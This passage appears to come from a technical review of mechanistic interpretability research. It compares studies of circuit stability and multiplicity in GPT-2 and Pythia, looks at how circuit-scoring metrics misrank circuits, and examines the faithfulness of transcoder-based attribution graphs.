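Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small and obtained 330 circuits. The circuits differed in their exact edges, but together they contained only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges (1.4 per cent). The most common edge appeared in 91.5 per cent of the circuits, and the fiftieth most common in just under half.

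### Several circuits that all do the task

Chen and colleagues set out to find circuits that work equally well and have as little in common as possible. They require a circuit to do the task alone, with every other edge set to zero instead of to its corrupted value, and call such a subgraph a sheaf. Their search gives each edge a switch and trains the switches by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights. After finding one circuit $R$, they search again with the loss

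$$L=L_{\text{fidelity}}+\lambda_sL_{\text{sparsity}}+\lambda_cL_{\text{complete}}+\lambda_oL_{\text{overlap}}.$$

The first term rewards correct answers and the second rewards using few edges. The third requires the rest of the model to fail when the circuit is removed, and the last penalises every edge the new circuit shares with $R$.

On the names task in GPT-2 small, this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent, which is about twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of the same sizes would share.

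The penalty accounts for much of the difference. With new random seeds and no penalty, two circuits for the same task overlapped by 18.5 per cent. Across nine benchmark tasks, the overlaps were 18.5 to 26.4 per cent without the penalty and 4.1 to 11.0 per cent with it. The 4.1 per cent figure therefore shows how different two working circuits can be, but it overstates the difference to expect between two ordinary runs.

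The two circuits mostly connect the same components in different ways. Their components overlap by 64 per cent, but two random selections of the same sizes would overlap by 54 per cent, because each circuit uses about 70 per cent of all the components.

Chen and colleagues explain the result with a counting argument. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores on a set of test prompts, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. With $E$ edges, there are $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits of size $s$. Divide the space of possible effects into boxes of width $\delta$. If there are more circuits than boxes, two circuits must fall into the same box, and their scores differ by at most $\delta$. The two circuits therefore give the same answer on every prompt where the leading answer is ahead by more than $2\delta$. If a box holds enough circuits, some two of them must also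 share few edges.

The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiments. Two circuits in the same box agree with each other, but they could both be wrong in the same way. The theorem separately assumes that the circuits stay close to the full model, and it also assumes that the effects of edges add up. The proof counts each attention head and MLP as one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most about $2^{152}$ circuits of any one size. Every prompt at least doubles the number of boxes, so beyond about 150 prompts the argument no longer guarantees a match.

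Some of the variety comes from a lenient definition of success, since a circuit for the names task only has to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning, another method that trains switches, with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4 per cent when the circuits only had to get the task right, and by 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The stricter goal excludes circuits that reach the right name in ways the model does not.

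An extreme case is a circuit with three edges that picks the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. The edge into the head supplies only the content that the head passes on, not information about which words to attend to, so the head presumably attends to all words equally. The circuit probably works because the head lowers the score of a name each time it appears, so the repeated name is lowered twice and the other name ends up with the higher score. This would be a way of counting names, and it would be much simpler than the circuit of Name Mover and S-Inhibition heads that researchers have described in the intact model.

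Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is indispensable, because removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more. Removing any two lowers it to about 31 per cent. This is strange for a chain, because cutting one link should disable it. When they banned all three edges from the search, they found no good circuit for the whole task, but they did find good ones for each of the two possible orders of the names. Here too, a narrower task is easier to perform with more than one circuit.

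Toy models show that the problem can remain even without sampling noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise work from 2025 by a team that included Méloux, who listed every possible explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit often allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size. Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability, meaning that it would be impossible to identify a single explanation even with unlimited data. They distinguish it from the instability they measured in language models, which better estimates could partly remove.

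### Many mechanisms or many descriptions of one

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has several mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found many different circuits, but conclude that these circuits describe a single mechanism.

The main task is copying. After a sequence such as A B C D, followed by other words and then A B C again, the model should predict D. Four conditions each used words from one frequency band, from rare to very common, and a fifth followed natural word frequencies. Running ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

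Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from repeated runs on the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within a band. Someone who compared a single circuit for rare words with a single circuit for common words could easily have concluded that the model copies them differently.

To test that conclusion, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. Specialised edges should improve accuracy mainly on their own band. The added edges achieved nothing without the shared edges. Together with the shared edges, they raised accuracy on other bands 81 per cent as much as on their own band in the smallest model, and 93 to 97 per cent as much in the other models.

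The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The threshold matters, because edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent in Pythia-1.4B and 45 to 67 per cent in the other models above 70 million. Requiring an edge to appear every time is a harsh test when the search is noisy. An edge that each run finds with a probability of 0.9 has only a 12 per cent chance of appearing in all of 20 independent runs.

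Two of their results fit the single mechanism less well. Circuits for rare words in Pythia-1.4B were 92.1 per cent accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rare ones. This may be because the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. The 97 per cent figure for Pythia-1.4B also depends on replacing the edges outside the circuit with values from a corrupted prompt. It falls to 66 per cent when average values are used instead, though the difference between a circuit's gain on its own band and its gain on other bands is then not statistically significant.

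To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed in six of these models that the two rules used different components, and the same tests found differences in both the structure and the behaviour of the circuits. In the Pythia models, by contrast, when they replaced the internal state at the final word with the state from a prompt in another band, the output followed the replacement at least 94 per cent of the time in the four larger models.

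For copying, the evidence favours one mechanism with many descriptions. It does not settle the names task. The two studies are less opposed than their conclusions suggest, because only Chen and colleagues penalised overlap between circuits. Their results also point towards a common core. The 20 circuits they found with this penalty shared just 11 edges, which they present as evidence against a core, but those 11 edges alone did the names task with more than 90 per cent accuracy. If 11 edges are enough for that, most of the roughly 930 edges in an average circuit add little, and the overlap between two circuits mainly reflects those less important edges.

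Another result gives reason to doubt that the two circuits with 4.1 per cent overlap are separate mechanisms. Removing the first circuit lowers accuracy to 46 per cent, about the level of guessing, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges are still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is also switched off. In both cases, the two circuits are not independent mechanisms running side by side.

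Removing only the 1,062 edges that are in the first circuit but not the second, while keeping the shared ones, would separate these possibilities. If the second circuit is an independent mechanism in the intact model, the model should still do the task. Another test is to compare the circuits' mistakes on new prompts, since both are perfect on the test prompts. Different mechanisms should fail on different prompts. For instance, a circuit that counts names should fail when the prompt mentions the recipient an extra time, even if the full model still answers correctly.

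The circuit may also vary within a task. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced circuits for individual prompts in the names task and found that the circuits fall into families according to the sentence template. A single circuit for the whole task would then be an average over procedures that really differ.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Comparisons between circuits assume that researchers can tell which circuits work. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the scores researchers use to judge this. The usual score is the KL divergence of the circuit's output from the full model's output when all edges outside the circuit are replaced. Geng and colleagues took pairs of circuits of equal size and checked which one more often gave the model's own answer on new prompts or, for the Greater-Than task, which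 one more often gave an end year later than the start year. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better score does worse on this test.

They first swapped some components of published circuits for four tasks for others, so that no search method was involved. With replacement values from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of pairs of altered circuits. This rate depended heavily on the replacement values. For Greater-Than, the score misranked 4.4 per cent of pairs with values from other prompts and 53.4 per cent with zeros. With zeros, the circuit ranked higher gave a later year 25.5 percentage points less often on average than the other circuit. Among circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and another automated method, Edge-SP, the score misranked 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs with values from other prompts.

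Some misranking would occur even with a perfect experiment, because the two measures capture different things. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 0.51 and the wrong name 0.49. A circuit that reverses these probabilities gives the wrong answer but has a divergence of less than 0.001, while a circuit that gives the right name 0.99 answers correctly but has a divergence of about 1.6. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that small changes can flip an answer when the two probabilities are close.

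They attribute part of the problem to what they call context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit may score well because it suits the artificial inputs. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 misrankings reversed. They chose those cases because the misranking persisted, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't show how much misranking overall it accounts for.

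Context distortion is a particular concern for circuits trained to work with the rest of the model set to zero, as those of Chen and colleagues were. Training can find a subnetwork that performs the task under those conditions even if the intact model never uses it that way. Such a circuit exists in the weights but does not explain how the model normally produces its answer.

### What researchers should report

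Méloux and colleagues recommend running every search on at least 100 bootstrap datasets and reporting the average overlap and the variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight combinations in their bootstrap results reaches it, and its circuit has a single edge. A fixed threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. Two circuits of seven edges that differ in one edge have an overlap of 0.75, while two circuits of 200 edges can differ in 22 edges and still reach 0.8. The overlap is more informative when reported with the circuit's size, its error and the overlap expected by chance.

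Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their tests. Before claiming that two circuits are different mechanisms, researchers should test each on the other's inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of evaluating a circuit with every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the selected edges. In Pythia-1.4B, this shortcut raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points and hid that those edges alone were not enough to perform the task. Repeating the search takes a lot of compute, though, as their extraction pipeline used about 736 hours of GPU time for models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

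Neither proposal addresses when a working circuit can be said to cause the behaviour. *Position*, from May 2026, argues that papers making causal claims should say so in the abstract, state how the experiment supports the claim, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. Two of Chen and colleagues' circuits illustrate its slogan, "Validation is not identification", because they pass the same validation but share almost no edges.

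*Position* supports its case with an audit of ten papers, none of which had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. A second audit found no such section in 30 papers, but the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to mention one. The proposal does not depend on these counts. For a circuit paper, the most useful assumption to test is that the chosen edges account for every route to the behaviour. A second search that penalises reusing those edges would test this directly.

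## Attribution graphs and the substitute models behind them

The circuits discussed so far consist mostly of whole attention heads and MLPs, which do many unrelated jobs, and even a single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, therefore replaces a language model's MLPs with a substitute made of units that are easier to interpret. For a single prompt, the substitute gives an attribution graph, which shows how much each active unit contributed directly to later units and to the predicted word. These contributions add up exactly, so the choice of attribution formula hardly matters compared with whether the substitute works in the same way as the original model.

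### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder is a separate network trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It usually has far more units, called features, than the MLP, but training penalises it for activating more than a few at once. Ideally, each feature then responds to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of basketball. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders to trace circuits through MLPs, whose nonlinearity otherwise makes it hard to follow one feature's effect on another.

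Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features' activations and the predicted MLP output are

$$a^\ell=\text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{k\le\ell}W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^k.$$

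JumpReLU keeps a value that is above a learned threshold and sets any other value to zero.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, 30 million features, with 235 active per average token, gave an error of 21.7 per cent. When the features replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

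A substitute that often gives a different answer from the original model can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt. They add the transcoder's error back in as a constant at every layer and token. They also fix the attention weights, and the factors by which normalisation layers rescale the residual stream, at their values in the original model. On that prompt, the adjusted substitute reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. Because the adjustment guarantees this match, the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

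### A graph with three features

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely outputs. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later node $t$ is the source's activation times a weight that is fixed for the prompt:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}(d_s^{\ell})^{\top}J_\ell\,e_t.$$

Here $d_s^\ell$ is the vector that $s$ adds at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction $t$ responds to. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the signal travels between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's incoming edge weights sum to its input before the threshold is applied.

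Suppose a model completes "The opposite of small is" with "big". In this invented example, feature A responds to "opposite", feature B to "small", and feature C promotes words for large things. C also receives input from an error node, R.

| Connection | Source activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B to C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| R to C | constant | none | 1 |
| C to "big" | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
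| B to "big" | 2 | $-0.5$ | $-1$ |

C's input is $3+2+1=6$. If its threshold is 3.5, C is active at 6, and the score of "big" is $3-1=2$.

Real graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune them by influence. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total entering each node. In the example, C gets 1/2 of its input from A, 1/3 from B and 1/6 from R, while "big" gets 3/4 from C and 1/4 from B. Multiplying the shares along each path and adding the paths gives a node's influence on the output. For a whole graph with a matrix $N$ of such shares, the sum over paths of every length is

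$$N+N^2+N^3+\dots=(I-N)^{-1}-I.$$

A has an influence of $3/4\times1/2=3/8$, B has $1/4+3/4\times1/3=1/2$, and R has 1/8.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and edges by a factor of 500. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand.

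Like other shares of a total, influence can differ greatly from the effect of removing a node. B has more influence than A, yet setting B to zero does not change the output. C falls from 6 to 4, which lowers the score of "big" by 1, but B's direct edge of $-1$ also disappears, which raises the score by 1, so it stays at 2. The same kind of cancellation made attribution patching miss some neurons.

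### Where attribution methods agree

Before the threshold, C's input is $a_A+a_B+1$, a linear function of the two activations. With a baseline of zero, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and one-at-a-time removal all attribute 3 to A and 2 to B. Neither the random-guessing theorem nor the conflict Srinivas and Fleuret identified applies to a linear function like this.

The sign of an edge is also safe to interpret, unlike the sign of the attribution for an applicant whose income is below the baseline. A feature's activation is never below its baseline of zero, so a positive edge always means that increasing the source feature's activation would raise the target's input.

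The methods agree only on direct effects, because features have thresholds. If A is set to zero, C's input falls to 3, below its threshold of 3.5, so C switches off. The score of "big" then drops by 3, from 2 to $-1$. Gradient times Input multiplies A's activation by the weights along its path to the output, which predicts a drop of only $3\times1\times0.5=1.5$. The methods therefore disagree again about A's total effect on the output, even though every edge in the graph is exact.

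### What the graph leaves out

Freezing attention hides why the model attended to one word rather than another. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it leaves out the interesting part of the computation, which is that the model attended to "Sally" because the word followed an earlier "Aunt".

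A multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended gave a similar result. The graph showed the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it determined that 1945 was the answer. The researchers investigated further and found three features that were active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features mattered. They write that in many such cases the graphs are "essentially useless".

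A graph also shows only active features, although the answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the question is about someone well known. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. Activation patching starts from such a comparison, whereas an attribution graph compares each feature only with its own absence.

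Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so they show that something affected the output but not where it came from. When a user asked Haiku for malware in scrambled capitals and the model refused, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the refusal could not be traced back to the request.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) measured how much the errors contribute in FLUX.1 schnell, a model that generates images from text. Its graphs explain the input to one chosen feature rather than the final image. For features in the text-processing part of the network, errors supplied 3.5 per cent of the input and other features 84 per cent. For features in the image-processing part, errors supplied 30 per cent and other features 46 per cent. The errors include contributions from features that the researchers did not have the compute to trace further,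 so better transcoders alone would not remove them all.

The names people give to features are another source of error. When Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Haiku write "during", they tried twelve prompts that the model completes with that word, and no feature was active on all of them. In their study of addition, they at first thought a feature for "6 plus 9" was for sums ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be more common where the concepts are less precise than numbers.

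### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through features. In the example with three features, it is 7/8, because R supplies the remaining 1/8. The completeness score takes the share of each node's input that does not come from errors and averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence. Averaged over the three features and the output, it is 0.95. (This use of "completeness" is unrelated to the axiom.)

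| Transcoder and model | Prompts | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, 18-layer model | one example | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| One transcoder per layer, 18-layer model | the same example | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Four cross-layer designs, Qwen3-8B-Base | average of 100 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.89–0.90 |
| Cross-layer, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | not given | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

The first two rows come from Ameisen and colleagues. The Qwen results come from *Cross-Layer TopK*, by Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026). The last row comes from *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open software library for training cross-layer transcoders. Other groups can therefore build working graphs on other models. The rows can't be used to rank the transcoders, because the models, prompts and numbers of active features differ.

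A graph can have a completeness score near 0.9 but a replacement score near 0.6 because a single error excludes a whole path from the replacement score. If 90 per cent of the input at every step came from features, the share of influence that passed through five steps without an error would be $0.9^5$, or 0.59. About 40 per cent of the influence on Qwen's answers therefore enters the graph through unexplained errors, even though the typical node looks well explained.

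The replacement score can also rise without a better reconstruction. Among Zhuo and colleagues' four designs, the JumpReLU version had the second-best replacement score but the worst reconstruction, leaving 32 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. It had 452 active features per token, compared with 360 or fewer for the others, which gave the graph more paths through features. Zhuo and colleagues used only prompts that Qwen completed correctly, so the scores may be lower when the model makes a mistake, which is when people most want an explanation.

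Vision models show how errors build up across layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced its last few MLPs, but worse when they replaced the MLPs in every layer for every part of the image.

### Whether the graph predicts interventions

Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98. Only the last digit was wrong, as expected from the graph. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but suppressing the 9 instead produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would predict, so the researchers warn against reading much into the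 exact digits.

In a broader test, they removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graphs was 0.72.

Mazur and colleagues ran a related test on three image generators. In each graph they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, removed them one at a time, and measured the effect on the rest. For image features, the median rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.69 in FLUX.1 schnell, 0.64 in FLUX.1 dev and 0.57 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For text features in FLUX.1 schnell, it was 0.56. Among pairs of features with similar predicted influence, the measured effects could differ by a factor of ten or more. The graphs therefore identify strong connections much better than they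 predict the size of an effect.

Both tests compare absolute values, so they do not check whether the graph gets the direction of an effect right. Ameisen and colleagues also held the attention patterns fixed during their interventions, so their tests could not reveal errors from freezing attention. Mazur and colleagues let the attention patterns change in response to their interventions, which is a harder test and may explain part of the difference in the results.

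Some of the agreement is almost automatic because the edge and the experiment use the same weights. With attention frozen, suppressing a feature must change the next feature nearly as the edge predicts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the informative effects are those further along the path. They also often had to push features to negative values to change the answer, and they chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. These choices make it easier to confirm that a mechanism exists than to measure how much it contributes.

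One layer after an intervention on a feature, the resulting changes in the substitute and original models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The difference grew over later layers, and the changes differed even more in size than in direction. A claim about a chain of many features therefore needs more testing than a claim about two neighbouring features.

Mazur and colleagues also tested whether a graph is more useful than a simpler way of choosing features. Image generators asked for a white stop sign tend to draw a red one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red along with three others, which they chose in different ways. When the three came from the graph, the model drew the requested colour in 82.1 per cent of images, against 76.7 per cent when they were features that tend to be active at the same time as the red one. That difference was not statistically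 significant. For this task, the graph's advantage was mainly that suppressing its features destroyed the object less often, in 13.8 per cent of images against 21.7 per cent.

### The right output by a different route

A transcoder learns to match an MLP's outputs on its training data, and many different functions can do that. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to copy a simple network that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. In 5 per cent of the training data, the first three inputs were 1 and the rest were 0. The transcoder learned a feature specifically for this combination, although the original network treats it like any other.

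A feature of this kind could compute $\max(0,\;x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and add the result to all three outputs. At $(1,1,1)$ it gives the correct output, $(1,1,1)$, with one active feature where the original method would use three. If $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the correct output is $(0.9,1,1)$, but the feature gives $(0.9,0.9,0.9)$. A graph built on it would show every output depending on every input. The feature and the original method agree at $(1,1,1)$ but behave differently around it, like the two functions in the proof of the random-guessing theorem.

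Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the original's slopes as well as its outputs, which removed the special feature in the toy model. Olah presents this result as preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where neurons serve several purposes at once. But current transcoders are far from matching the original's slopes. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the transcoder's slopes and the MLP's on one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

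Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps that the model takes. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand. Its first layer computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true, and does the same for $c$ and $d$. Its second layer checks whether both conditions hold. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any features in the second. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. Separate transcoders for each layer were just as accurate and kept the two steps.

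The cross-layer transcoder's graph would have no error nodes, so its replacement and completeness scores would both be 1 even though it shows the wrong mechanism.

According to Lange and colleagues, the penalty on active features leads training to favour early features that contribute to later layers in place of later features. Once a feature is active, contributing to more layers adds little to the penalty, because the penalty depends on the combined length of the feature's output vectors. For example, four perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a combined length of 2 if they belong to one feature, but count as a total length of 4 if they belong to four separate features.

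They found signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder for Qwen also used few features of its own in the last layers, averaging 0.9 in the final layer compared with 13.8 in the third.

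The choice of transcoder can change the explanation of a behaviour. Gemma-2-2B completes a phrase from the MIT software licence with "sell". The graph from a cross-layer transcoder suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. The graph from separate transcoders included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also affected the output in an invented licence. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead.

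This is good evidence that the verb features have a real effect, but it doesn't show that the rest of the second graph is right. Lange and colleagues accept that nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, and that some of the intermediate steps may be artifacts of the separate transcoders.

Cross-layer transcoders skip layers partly by design. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, separate transcoders produced a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version replaced them with features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read if the later layers only amplify the same signal. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graph is unfaithful if the layers interact, for instance if features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other. To test whether the layers interact, Lange and colleagues propose blocking the signal between two of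 them. The behaviour should fail if the later layer depends on what the earlier one computed.

One reader of the original post argued that a different mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than true and false. Lange and colleagues welcomed the test but replied that two different multiplication procedures can agree on every input, and that a circuit should still show which one the model uses. Another reader thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. The reply was that the penalty makes such omissions systematic. The proposed remedy is to apply the penalty separately for each layer a feature affects. It is still uncertain whether this works, since a reader who tried it on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

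### Training a second transcoder

Even transcoders of the same design can learn different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting point. They counted two features as the same if both their input and their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. When each transcoder had 32,000 features, about 30 per cent had a match in the other run. With a million features each, about 2 per cent did, and the matched features accounted for 14 per cent of all activations.

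At most sizes, the majority of the matching features were close copies of single MLP neurons. For all but one of the transcoders whose graphs the researchers examined, such copies made up at least 40 per cent of the nodes in the last third of the layers, so this part of a graph may be fairly reproducible. They were less common in early layers. The neurons themselves may also be a better basis for graphs than Ameisen and colleagues found. Shabalin and Piotrowski added one trained linear correction to a model that kept only its most active neurons. It then matched the original model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately.

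Two graphs may support the same explanation even if their features match poorly. For example, two transcoders might divide the idea of basketball into different features, which a researcher would then group under the same label. Comparing the groups and testing both graphs with the same interventions would show whether the explanations agree.

Reconstruction accuracy cannot determine which set of features to use. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started training a transcoder from the directions of the MLP's neurons instead of random ones, it reached the same loss faster, but the share of features whose input direction resembled a neuron's rose from 11 to 92 per cent.
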